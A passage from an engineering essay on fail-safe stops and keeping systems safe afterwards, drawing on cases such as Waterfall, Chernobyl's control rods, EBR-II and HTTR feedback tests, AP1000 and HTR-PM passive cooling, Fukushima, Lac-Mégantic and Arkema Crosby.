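A vigilance device requires the driver to respond repeatedly, which a motionless leg cannot do. After an interval, it typically shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and then applies the brakes if the driver still has not responded. In more advanced "task-linked" versions, ordinary driving actions count as responses, so an active driver gets fewer interruptions.

New South Wales had already fitted vigilance devices to several types of train, though not to the type that crashed. A study for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that the version on the state's double-deck intercity trains would have prevented the accident. The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 70 seconds before the train overturned. Within that time the device would have started emergency braking and slowed the train by at least 10 km/h, enough to keep it upright.

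A vigilance device would only narrowly have prevented the accident. Only the task-linked, speed-sensitive versions could complete their cycle in under a minute, and on another stretch of line a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time. The NSW Ministry of Transport therefore did not regard a vigilance device as a completely reliable substitute for a dead-man device. A vigilance device also shows only that the driver can still respond. A driver who acknowledges the light out of habit may have stopped paying attention to the line.

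The investigators also listed a speed-limiting system among the missing defences. It would have acted on the danger itself, a train going too fast for the curve, whether the driver was unconscious, distracted or mistaken.

 

### People who have to act

The train at Waterfall had one more safeguard, a guard with an emergency brake in his compartment. Pulling it took no particular skill, but he first had to realise that the train was out of control. Speeding was common there, with at least 37% of trains that January exceeding the limit on the same stretch. He was probably very tired, he knew the driver as a cautious man, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers at all. The railway had never trained him to recognise a runaway train. He noticed that something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

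Alarms do not necessarily solve this problem. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, during a toxic gas release that killed four workers. Perez recounts that the staff attributed the alarms to a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the pipes.

An escalator's stop button is simple to use. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override all other functions. Yet no rider pressed the button in the fatal accident near Boston in February 2026. About a dozen people walked past the trapped man before anyone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two people briefly pulled at him before moving on, so indifference doesn't fully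 explain why nobody pressed the button.

In the July accident on the same escalator, after the publicity campaign, the person just ahead of the trapped rider pressed the button within about two minutes. The rider had a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). In June, passers-by had also stopped an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge, and firefighters freed the trapped person unhurt, according to Cambridge Fire Department's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

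The quicker responses do not prove that the campaign worked. Riders may have learned just as much from news coverage of the death. The circumstances also differed, since the February accident happened before five in the morning and many of those who passed were on an adjacent staircase. Having someone on duty to respond may help more. WMSC, the commission that oversees safety on Washington's metro, reports in *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) that a station manager shut down an escalator about 57 seconds after a person with a pushcart fell on it.

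Training does not guarantee that an operator will decide to stop, either. Airline pilots know how to break off an unstable approach, yet only about 3% of such approaches end in the required go-around. Most of the rest presumably end in a normal landing, which makes it easier for pilots to continue the next time, much as frequent speeding made a fast train seem normal at Waterfall. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

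A simple stop button removes the need for skill, but someone still has to decide that there is an emergency, that the button is the right response and that they are the one who should press it.

Rules can partly settle in advance what triggers a stop. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required guards to lay explosive charges on the rail behind a stalled train. A driver who set off a charge had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, just as a loss of current in a closed track circuit signals danger. The rule still relied on the driver knowing and obeying it.

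### Misuse and passenger alarms

If anyone can trigger a stop, pranksters can too. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes per use. A needless stop on an escalator can injure riders, and it may be impossible to find out who pressed the button.

Transport authorities have mostly responded to misuse with penalties. Passenger alarms in London in 1933 carried a warning of a £5 fine for improper use, and London's railway byelaws still make it an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. A fine is better than hiding the button, as Washington's transit authority once did, because it leaves the button available in a real emergency. It may still make an uncertain rider hesitate, so a notice should state the button's purpose as well as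 the penalty for misuse.

There is a strong case for letting anyone stop an escalator, because a false stop usually does much less harm than a missed one. But stopping a train between stations can leave passengers in a tunnel with a fire or smoke, far from an exit and from anyone who could help, so the passenger alarm there only alerts the driver. When Parliament first required passenger alarms in 1868, it likewise asked for a way to communicate with the crew rather than a way to stop the train. This arrangement is sensible because passengers are well placed to notice smoke in their carriage, and the driver knows where the train can safely stop. It also reduces the harm that a prankster can do.

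Its weakness is that passengers may not know whether anyone has received the message. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because people perceived little or no response. At Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train while two of its six cars were still in the tunnel. The investigators considered the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park a possible underlying factor.

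Perez points out that in both cases the passengers used the alarm properly and it worked as designed, but they got no answer. An alarm that leaves the decision to the driver needs a quick reply, by voice or at least by an automatic message, because frightened passengers who hear nothing may leave the train on their own.

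## Choosing the force that makes the stop happen

Once a trigger starts a stop, some force has to move the control rods, valves or brake blocks, even if the power is off and the operator is absent. Engineers therefore try to have that force in place the whole time the machine is running, with normal power or pressure holding it back, so that removing the power or pressure stops the machine.

A force that has to be produced on demand is less dependable than one that is already present. A stop that relies on a pump starting will fail if the pump doesn't start.

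### Rods, springs and air brakes

Pressurised-water reactors are the most common type of power reactor. In most of them, the control rods hang above the core from magnetic grips. Current through a coil keeps each grip closed. When the shutdown system cuts the current, the grips open and the rods, which absorb neutrons, fall into the core. The IAEA places these rods in category D because their release depends on an external signal.

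The spring-return valves on a chemical reactor work on the same principle. Compressed air pushes on a piston or flexible diaphragm and keeps the spring squeezed until the air pressure fails.

The spring must overcome friction and the pressure of the fluid in the pipe, and it gets weaker as it extends. A closing valve often needs the most force at the end of its travel, to seal. Suppose a spring pushes with 4,000 newtons when fully compressed and 2,500 when the valve is almost shut, but sealing takes 3,000. When the air fails, the valve will start to close promptly but then leak. The designer has to size the spring so that it still pushes hard enough to seal the valve when it is almost shut.

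On a train, the force has to reach every carriage. George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, sent compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive when the driver wanted to stop. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the carriages behind the break had no brakes. Westinghouse patented the automatic air brake in 1872, the year of Robinson's patent for the closed track circuit, and it reverses the arrangement in much the same way:

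1. While the train runs, the locomotive keeps the pipe at full pressure, and air from the pipe fills a tank on each carriage.
2. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on each carriage connects the tank to the brake cylinder, and air from the tank presses the brakes on.
3. When the pressure in the pipe returns, the valve releases the brakes and the tank refills.

In a train's air brake system, pressure in a pipe running along the train keeps the brakes off. When that pressure drops, compressed air stored in each carriage applies them. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose also lets air out, so if the train breaks in two, both halves stop without anyone's help.

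### How long a falling rod takes

An object falling freely from rest drops a height h in time t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a control rod with 4 m to fall, that gives √(8/9.8), or about 0.9 seconds.

Real control rods drop more slowly than an object in free fall. In *Supplemental Response to NRC Bulletin No. 96-01*, Terry (1996) reported drop times to the regulator for the two reactors at Comanche Peak in Texas, each with 53 clusters of rods. The average times were 1.44 and 1.45 seconds when the fuel was fairly new, and 1.46 and 1.47 seconds later on. The slowest cluster took 1.52 seconds. Rods in this type of reactor travel a little under 4 m, so they take more than 1.5 times as long as they would in free fall.

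Part of the extra time passes before the rod moves. NRC licensing requirements for a similar reactor allow at most 2.4 seconds from when the voltage in the holding coil begins to decay until the rod reaches the dashpot, a narrow section of tube that cushions its landing. *Description of Amendment Request* (1988) gives a limit of 3 seconds for a reactor at Arkansas Nuclear One, also measured from when the drive loses power.

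Most of the remaining difference comes from the water, which the rod has to push aside in a narrow tube while the coolant flows upwards against it. This is why the 2.4-second limit applies with all the main pumps running. Stabel, Fuchs and Kim, engineers at the German reactor builder Kraftwerk Union, list the rods' weight, the opposing flow and friction as the main influences on the drop time. They calculated, and checked by experiment, that an earthquake's shaking adds less than a second. A full second would lengthen the Comanche Peak times by about two-thirds, so the safety analysis has to allow for earthquake delay.

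### Heat as the stopping force

Some reactors can reduce their own power without any separate device. A chain reaction is steady when each fission leads, on average, to one more. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

In a core with negative temperature feedback, heating lowers the reactivity and therefore the fission power. The structure expands, so more neutrons escape, and the hotter uranium captures more neutrons without splitting. The rise in temperature both triggers and drives this drop in power, so no grip or valve is needed to start it.

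Chang, Mohr and colleagues, in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, describe the effect for slow changes in a sodium-cooled reactor with an equation:

δρ = A × δP + B × δ(P/F) + C × δT

Here δ means "change in", ρ is reactivity, P is power, F is coolant flow and T is the temperature of the coolant entering the core. A, B and C are properties of the reactor, all negative in this one. When the control rods are locked and the reactor has settled at a new power, the three terms must add up to zero.

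If the pumps slow down, P/F rises and the second term lowers the reactivity. Power then falls until it roughly matches the reduced flow. If the coolant instead returns to the core too warm, the third term lowers the reactivity. As the power falls, the fuel cools and adds back some reactivity, so the incoming coolant has to be warm enough to cancel that gain.

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho regained about 0.30 dollars of reactivity as its power fell from full to zero. A dollar is a unit of reactivity, and a reactor a full dollar above balance can surge in a fraction of a second. Each degree of warming at the inlet removed about 0.007 dollars, so the inlet had to warm by about 43°C (0.30/0.007) to bring the fission power to zero.

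### The EBR-II tests

On 3 April 1986, the reactor's operators tested both cases from full power. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) reports that the first test began with the reactor producing 60 MW and sodium entering the core at 344°C. The operators bypassed the automatic shutdown for loss of coolant flow, switched off the motors that move the control rods, and then cut power to the main pumps.

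The pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. Core temperatures rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped as the fission power fell towards zero. Neither the operators nor any automatic system intervened until the end of the 15-minute test, when the control rods went in.

Before the test, Planchon, Golden and colleagues predicted that the hottest fuel cladding might reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainty, which was above the usual limit of 715°C for an expected fault (*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, 1987). To justify exceeding that limit, the team had heated fuel in a furnace and run a test assembly in the reactor until it failed. The measured coolant temperatures agreed well with the predictions, and the test did no damage.

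In the second test, the team left the core's pumps running but stopped the flow in the secondary sodium loop, which carried the heat away to make steam. They also kept the backup coolers from starting automatically. The sodium entering the core warmed up, the power fell, and the temperature levelled off about 45°C above where it started, close to the simple estimate. The sodium leaving the core never got hotter than it had been at full power.

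These results are impressive, but feedback did not act alone in the first test. A battery ran a small auxiliary pump, and the main pumps slowed gradually because their heavy motor-generator sets kept spinning. A clutch with its own power supply spread that energy over the rundown. According to Planchon and colleagues, a sudden loss of flow at high power would have required the control rods. A special shutdown trigger based on core temperature stayed armed for this reason but never tripped. In another full-power test in the series, the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, and the predicted peak was only 672°C even with the auxiliary pump off. The spinning machinery therefore contributed to the stop, and a designer who wanted the same result would have to guarantee that machinery's contribution as well as the feedback.

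Feedback can also be too weak to counter a fault. A control rod moving out of the core could easily have overpowered it, so the team switched off the rod motors. How well feedback works also depends on the fuel. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well, so it ran fairly cool and added little reactivity when the power fell. Oxide fuel, which most power reactors use, runs hotter and adds more, so a reactor using it would generally respond less well to the same faults.

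### Full power at the HTTR

Japan's High-Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) has a graphite core cooled by helium. On 27 March 2024, while it was running at its full 30 MW, its operators stopped all the helium circulators and kept the control rods from going in. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the core heated up briefly and that the power dropped to nearly zero within 15 minutes.

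About 14 hours into the test, the power rose again. The core had cooled, which returned some reactivity, and much of the xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. The power then settled at about 1.2%, or 360 kW. The fuel stayed below its 1,600°C limit throughout and, according to the agency's analysis, settled at about 800°C.

This test also apparently had help from the separate system that cools the outside of the reactor vessel, since JAEA lists only the circulators as switched off in the full-power run. Both were off in a 2022 test, but that test started from 9 MW.

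The second rise shows an important limit of temperature feedback, which balances a reactor and does not switch it off. At a steady 1.2%, the chain reaction is still going, so in the IAEA's terms the HTTR had reached a controlled state but not a safe one. Control rods or some other absorber would still have to finish the job. (The heat that fuel gives off after the chain reaction ends is a separate problem.)

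### The shutdown defect at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, 23 days after the EBR-II tests, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were also running a test in which pumps slowed down. Four of its eight main pumps drew their power from a turbine that was coasting to a stop. As at EBR-II, less coolant flow meant a hotter core. The cooling water was boiling, so less flow also meant more steam. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, and in the RBMK design that raised the reactivity, whereas the heating at EBR-II had lowered it.

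At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The timeline in Nuclear Engineering International lists power surge alarms three seconds later. The operating log records severe shocks and the rods stopping before they reached the bottom.

The rods themselves probably made the surge worse. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, explains the defect. Most rods had a graphite section, called a displacer, attached below the neutron-absorbing part. It was meant to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up, because water would waste neutrons by absorbing them. When a rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the 7 m core, with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below.

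When a fully raised rod started down, the absorber entered the top of the core, as intended, but at the bottom the graphite pushed out the water. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reactivity there went up. This might not have mattered much in a small core, where the two ends affect each other strongly. But just before the accident, the upper and lower halves of the RBMK core were behaving almost like separate reactors, and nearly all the rods were fully raised.

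The rods were also slow because they fitted tightly in their water-filled channels. They took 18 seconds to insert fully, or about 0.4 m per second at a steady speed. At that speed, they would have moved about 1.2 m in the three seconds before the alarms, almost exactly the length of the water column that the graphite had to push out. The alarms therefore came at about the point where the harmful effect was complete and most of the absorber was still outside the core.

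The advisory group calls the rods' effect only "probably" decisive, because the slowing pumps were already adding reactivity and other triggers are possible. It also argues, rightly it seems, that the exact sequence hardly matters, because a shutdown system that could have caused the accident was unacceptable either way. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the effect in 1983, and the chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes. No changes followed, apparently because many people believed the conditions for the effect would never arise.

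A stopping force has to act in the safe direction from the start of its movement, whatever position the machine is in when the stop is triggered. A designer who checked only the final position of the Chernobyl control rods would have found nothing wrong, because fully inserted rods would have shut the reactor down. A better check is to calculate the hazard at small steps along the part's whole travel, from each possible starting position. If the hazard increases at any step, the designer has to either change the design or show that the machine can survive the increase.

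The alternative is to forbid the dangerous starting positions, which the RBMK's rules did in part by requiring operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Operators thought this rule was for balancing power across the core and did not know that their emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Even 15 rods' worth did not guarantee a safe shutdown, because the position of each rod also mattered. A stop that works only if people keep the machine within such limits still depends on operator competence before the emergency begins.

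After the accident, Soviet engineers fitted rods that left no water column towards the bottom of the core, and cut the full insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They also added 24 fast rods to each reactor, meant to take effect within 2.5 seconds.

### What can defeat each force

Gravity, springs, stored pressure and batteries can all drive a stop after the main power has gone. They fail in different ways.

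| Force | What weakens or exhausts it | What can jam or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Nothing, as long as the machine stays upright | Deposits, bent guides, water that cannot get out of the way |
| Spring | Corrosion, fatigue or a break | A valve stem that has stuck, air that cannot escape |
| Stored pressure | Leaks and repeated use | Closed taps, ice, no room for the fluid that has to move |
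| Battery | Discharge, age and cold | A broken wire, a failed switch, a seized motor |

**Gravity** is the most dependable of the four, but a falling part can still be slowed. NRC's *Information Notice No. 94-72* (1994) describes slow control rods at the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. As each rod fell, water had to flow up into the space above it, normally through four small ball valves, but corrosion products had made these valves stick. In March 1994, 12 of the 61 rods took between 2.06 and 2.88 seconds to drop, against a limit of 1.66 seconds. Dropping the rods repeatedly, in one case 47 times, fixed the problem for a while, but three rods were slow again by June.

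Normal operation had not exposed the fault, because little water has to flow when a rod moves slowly. The consequences were limited, though. At Oconee, a South Carolina plant with the same problem, the operator calculated that a rod would still drop within 3 seconds with all four valves stuck.

Gravity doesn't work if the part has to move upwards or the machine may tip over, so some ship reactors use **springs** to drive their rods in. A spring can also sit right beside the part it moves, which leaves fewer parts between them that could fail. The typical problem is long idleness, because a valve that has stood open for a year may be stuck too firmly for the spring to move. A blocked exhaust port also stops the spring from moving the valve, because air trapped in the actuator keeps holding the spring back after the supply has failed.

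**Stored pressure** can deliver a large force in any direction. Boiling-water reactors use it because their control rods enter from below, against gravity. Pressurised water drives the rods up, and the water they displace has to drain into discharge piping. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in June 1980, part of that piping was already full, and 76 of the 185 rods failed to go in completely. The operators needed several attempts over about a quarter of an hour to insert them fully.

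Pressure also leaks away. In July 2013, an oil train parked above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic was held partly by its locomotives' air brakes. After firefighters shut down the engine that maintained the air pressure, the pressure slowly fell and the brakes weakened. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Heavy lorries avoid this problem because a spring applies their parking brakes and air pressure holds them off, so a leak puts the brakes on.

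A **battery** differs from the other three because it cannot push anything without a complete circuit and a motor or magnet. A broken wire therefore usually leaves the machine running, the reverse of a de-energise-to-trip arrangement. A battery is still the natural choice when the machine needs control throughout the stop, as with a humanoid robot that has to balance while it comes to a standstill. The designer then has to provide continuous monitoring of the battery and its wiring, and should make the machine stop while there is still enough charge to do it.

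## Keeping the system safe after it has stopped

A force that stops a machine does not necessarily keep it safe afterwards. Control rods end a reactor's chain reaction in about two seconds, but the fuel goes on giving off heat for months. Brakes can stop a train on a slope fairly quickly, but gravity keeps pulling on it for as long as it stands there. Keeping a system safe usually takes far longer than stopping it, and may need different equipment, supplies and people.

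### How much heat a stopped reactor gives off

Fission splits uranium atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive. These keep decaying after the chain reaction ends, releasing heat known as decay heat. Control rods cannot reduce this heat, because they work by absorbing neutrons and the decay doesn't depend on neutrons.

The products of a single fission release energy at a rate that falls roughly as t^(−1.2), where t is the time since the fission. Adding up all the fissions during a reactor's run gives a formula that engineers usually name after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

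P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds that the reactor ran. (In Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, a note on spent reactor fuel, the laboratory reports that the formula does not seem to appear in the papers usually cited for it.)

Suppose a large power reactor has produced 3,400 MW of heat for a year, so T is about 31.5 million seconds. A day after shutdown, t is 86,400 seconds, and the two terms in the brackets are about 0.103 and 0.032. Multiplying the difference by 0.0622 gives 0.0044, so the fuel is still producing 0.44% of full power, or 15 MW.

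Turning boiling water into steam takes about 2.26 MJ per kilogram. Over a day, 15 MW adds up to 1.3 million MJ, enough to boil away about 580 tonnes of water. The same calculation for other times gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 34 MW | 1,300 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 15 MW | 580 tonnes |
| 3 days | 0.32% | 11 MW | 410 tonnes |
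| 7 days | 0.24% | 8 MW | 310 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 170 tonnes |

A reactor's decay heat falls by more than half between the first hour and the first day after shutdown, but then takes more than a week to halve again. The reactor therefore needs a lot of cooling at first and a moderate amount for a long time.

These figures are approximate. Argonne expects formulas of this kind to overstate the heat by up to a factor of two, but it was mainly concerned with fuel that had cooled for months or years. Other sources give higher figures for the first few days. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives about 2% of full power within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A designer sizing a water tank should use the higher figures.

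### How the AP1000 lasts 72 hours

The AP1000, built by the American company Westinghouse, is a pressurised-water reactor of about this size. If it loses all outside power and its standby diesel generators fail to start, it passes its decay heat from one body of water to another and finally to the air outside:

1. A bank of C-shaped tubes sits in a large tank of cool water inside the containment, higher than the reactor's cooling loops. About two minutes into the blackout, valves open and let the reactor's hot water circulate through the tubes. It cools there and sinks back to the core, and the difference in density keeps the flow going.
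2. After some hours the water in the tank boils, and steam fills the containment.
3. The steam condenses on the inside of the containment's steel wall. A gutter catches the water and returns it to the tank.
4. Instruments open valves on a second tank, on the roof. Its water runs down the outside of the steel wall and evaporates, while air rising through the surrounding building carries the vapour away.

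The valves on the tubes open if they lose air pressure or receive a signal, according to the NRC training manual *Passive Core Cooling System*. Once the valves are in position, the water flows without pumps. The IAEA classifies this as category D, which means passive execution after an active start.

The NRC expects the inner tank to boil after about two hours, whereas Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* gives five hours. Westinghouse assumes that decay heat is 1% of full power after two hours and 0.5% after 36 hours, higher than the 0.86% and 0.39% given by the formula.

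The roof tank largely sets the time limit. It holds 2.8 million litres of water, or about 2,800 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Final module installed at Vogtle 3* (2020). By the formula, a 3,400 MW reactor gives off about 3.9 million MJ in the first three days after shutdown, enough to boil away about 1,700 tonnes. This leaves a margin, but Westinghouse's higher heat figures would reduce it, as would any water that runs off the wall without evaporating.

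The inner tank loses little water as long as the gutter returns the condensed water to it. In normal operation the gutter drains elsewhere, and valves have to shut to redirect the water to the tank. When NRC staff reviewed changes to this part of the design, they wanted the inner tank to hold enough water for 72 hours without a refill.

After 36 hours the reactor's cooling water should be down to 420°F (216°C), which Westinghouse calls safe shutdown. The decay heat is still falling by then, but the roof tank is also draining, and somebody eventually has to refill it.

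### What has to happen after 72 hours

The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a chapter of the agency's review of the design, lists what the plant needs after 72 hours. Plant staff start small "ancillary" diesel generators to power the instruments and a pump, which moves water from another tank on the site to the roof tank and the used-fuel pool. They also open doors and run fans to cool the control room and the electronics.

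The NRC required the plant to keep all this equipment on site, with supplies for at least seven days, after which it may rely on deliveries. The equipment doesn't have to start automatically, but it must be easy to connect and must survive earthquakes and high winds, which could also keep outside help away. If the containment leaks at the highest permitted rate, it will need extra water after about a month.

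Westinghouse advertises that cooling can continue indefinitely after 72 hours "with some operator actions to transfer water". This is a fair description, but the cooling does depend on those actions. The staff have three days to prepare for the transfer, which engineers planned years earlier. That is far easier than diagnosing a fault within minutes, as the crew at Three Mile Island had to do.

The plant may also need operators during the first three days. The NRC reviewed a risk analysis that assumed all the plant's non-safety systems had failed. The estimated frequency of a large radioactive release was then above the agency's goal of one in a million per reactor per year. The estimate met the goal only when the analysts counted manual controls that let operators start the passive systems if the automatic signals do not. The assumption is severe, but the result shows that a design that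 needs no operator in the expected case can still rely on one as a backup.

The equipment needed after 72 hours is also regulated less strictly than the tanks and valves. Plant rules set time limits for repairing it, but the owner doesn't have to shut down the reactor if a repair overruns. Anyone relying on the AP1000 beyond 72 hours should therefore ask how often the diesels and the pump are out of service.

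### The HTR-PM tests

A reactor can avoid the refilling problem if its core loses heat to its surroundings quickly enough on its own. The HTR-PM, a plant in Shandong, China, has two helium-cooled reactors, called modules, that share a turbine. Their uranium sits in thousands of coated particles inside graphite balls about the size of billiard balls.

Engineers from Tsinghua University tested one module on 23 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, according to Dong (2025) in *Featured article on Nature Communications*. Each module was producing 200 MW of heat when the team cut power to its helium blower and feedwater pump. The team then tracked reactor temperatures for 50 hours. Temperatures peaked at around 900°C, according to Duckett in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, then dropped and levelled off. The fuel particles can withstand 1,620°C. Nuclear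 Engineering International reported that temperatures stabilised after about 35 hours.

In the Japanese HTTR test, the operators kept the control rods out and the core reduced its own power. The HTR-PM tests instead examined whether decay heat could escape without pumps. The shutdown rods went in as usual, and the chain reaction ended. The decay heat travelled through the graphite and the vessel wall by conduction, radiation and natural circulation to a cooling system outside the vessel.

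This works because the core produces little heat per unit volume. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that its power density is about 3.2 MW per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth of that in a pressurised-water reactor. One day after shutdown from design power, a cubic metre of HTR-PM core gives off about 14 kW by the decay-heat formula, compared with more than 400 kW for the same volume of a pressurised-water core.

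The core's size also matters, because a core twice as large in every dimension, with the same power density, would produce eight times the heat but have only four times the surface to lose it through. Dong explains that designers of such reactors therefore commonly limit each module to about 200 MW and add modules to build a bigger plant.

This approach limits each reactor's output. At the design power density, a 3,400 MW core would fill about 1,060 cubic metres, compared with about 35 for a pressurised-water reactor. A plant of that size would instead need about 14 modules of 250 MW, each with its own vessel. The Chinese team estimates that electricity from the HTR-PM costs about 20% more than from commercial pressurised-water plants. The team expects mass production to close the gap, but it has not yet done so.

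The two modules behaved as the designers had predicted, and because decay heat keeps falling, there is little reason to think a longer test would have ended differently. But the result is narrower than some headlines suggested. The tests ran at 80% of each module's rated power of 250 MW, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* by GRS, a German organisation that assesses reactor safety. The engineers also kept control of the helium pressure to protect the equipment. GRS says simple calculations suggest that passive cooling would be sufficient even if the helium escaped, but the engineers did not test this.

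Other hazards remain. Water in the steam generator is at higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could push water into the core, where it would raise reactivity and corrode the graphite. Air could also corrode the graphite, though a serious inflow would probably require two leaks at once. GRS therefore describes the HTR-PM as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics and, like the IAEA, advises against calling the whole reactor inherently safe.

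### The valves at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan also had passive cooling, but it shut itself off when the plant needed it most.

The system consisted of two isolation condensers. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor rises into tubes in a tank of water, turns back into water and flows down to the reactor under gravity. The steam line is normally open, so opening a valve on the return line is enough to start the condenser. The tanks hold enough water for about eight hours, according to the American Nuclear Society, and then need refilling.

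On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the reactor shut down automatically. The IAEA's log of the accident records that both condensers started at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. For the next three-quarters of an hour, the operators switched cooling on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. Then the tsunami flooded the diesel generators and the batteries.

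The condensers needed no power to run, but their pipes had isolation valves to seal off the reactor if a pipe broke and spilled radioactive steam. The circuit that detected such a break worked on the de-energise-to-trip principle, so losing its own power triggered the same signal as a broken pipe. When the batteries failed, the circuit signalled the valves to close. Some of the valves' motors apparently still had enough power to move them. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condensers did not work from then on.

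*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in that situation. Closing the valves was fail-safe for a broken pipe, because it would have kept the steam in, but it was the worst possible response to lost cooling. The vent on the chemical reactor vessel had a similar conflict. By contrast, the valves that start the flow through the AP1000's tubes open when they lose air pressure.

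The loss of power also disabled the indicators, so operators in the control room could not see whether the valves were open, and for hours people directing the response believed that the condensers were still cooling the reactor. Had the valves stayed open, the core would not have started to overheat that evening, and the staff would have had several hours to arrange to refill the tanks, which was still necessary to save the reactor.

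### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

A train's safe state is standing still, but on a slope something has to hold it there. The oil train that ran into Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 had been standing on a downhill stretch of main line at Nantes, a few miles away. The engineer parked it at about 10:50 p.m. with 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*.

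The engineer set the hand brakes, which work mechanically and don't need air, on the five locomotives and two other cars. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own, and required the engineer to test this. JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014), which circulated the Board's findings to industrial fire crews, explains that the locomotives' air brakes were still on during the test, so it showed only that both kinds of brake combined could hold the train.

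One locomotive was still running, and its compressor kept up the air pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters put it out and switched off the engine, in line with the railway's policy. This was a sensible response to an engine fire, but the engine was also helping to hold the train, which the firefighters probably had no reason to suspect.

The air then began to leak. A slow leak may not trigger a train's automatic brakes. The locomotives' independent brakes need air pressure to stay on, so the leak gradually released them. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to move. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that it rolled about 7.2 miles and reached 65 mph before derailing in the town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people and drove 2,000 from their homes.

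An example with invented numbers shows why the brake test was misleading. Suppose the slope pulls on a train with 600 kilonewtons, the hand brakes can resist 250, and the air brakes can resist 500. With both on, the brakes can resist 750, so the train passes the test. If the air brakes then leak and lose 100 kilonewtons an hour, the total falls to 600 after an hour and a half, and the train rolls away. If the hand brakes could resist 600 on their own, the train would stay in place despite the leak.

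A test of a safe state should therefore switch off everything that might later run out. The rule at Nantes required this, but it depended on one person following it late at night. A simple physical barrier would have depended less on that person. Canadian rules at the time did not require the kind of restraint that would have prevented the runaway, according to Railway Age's *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster*.

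### The refrigerated peroxides at Crosby

Arkema's chemical plant at Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and catch fire unless they stay cold. The company had stopped production before Hurricane Harvey arrived in August 2017, but the warehouses still held peroxides that needed to be kept cold.

Arkema had planned for a loss of cooling, with backup power, refrigerated trailers on standby and a "ride-out crew" that stayed through the storm. But the flood rose above the level the equipment was designed for, and the plant lost both main and backup power. The crew moved the peroxides into the trailers. ICIS's *US Chem Safety Board report cites lack of industry guidance* (2018) recounts that the water then cut off the trailers' power too, and the crew could not move the peroxides any further. The flood eventually forced everyone on the site to leave.

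According to CSB's *Arkema Inc. Chemical Plant Fire*, the plant lost its refrigeration on 29 August, the authorities evacuated everyone within a mile and a half the next day, and peroxides in the trailers began to burn on 31 August. The first fire came less than 72 hours after the flooding began, according to AIHA's *CSB* (2018), a news item from an American occupational-hygiene association. In all, more than 350,000 pounds (about 160 tonnes) burned.

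The crew appear to have been capable and to have done what they could. Their warehouses, backup power and trailers all stood on the same flooded ground and needed power, so they were not the separate layers of protection they seemed to be. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, concludes that a store like this may need several independent layers, so that one event cannot remove them all. The flood also forced the crew to leave. A plan to send a more skilled crew would have failed too, because nobody could have worked there.

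### Working out a grace period

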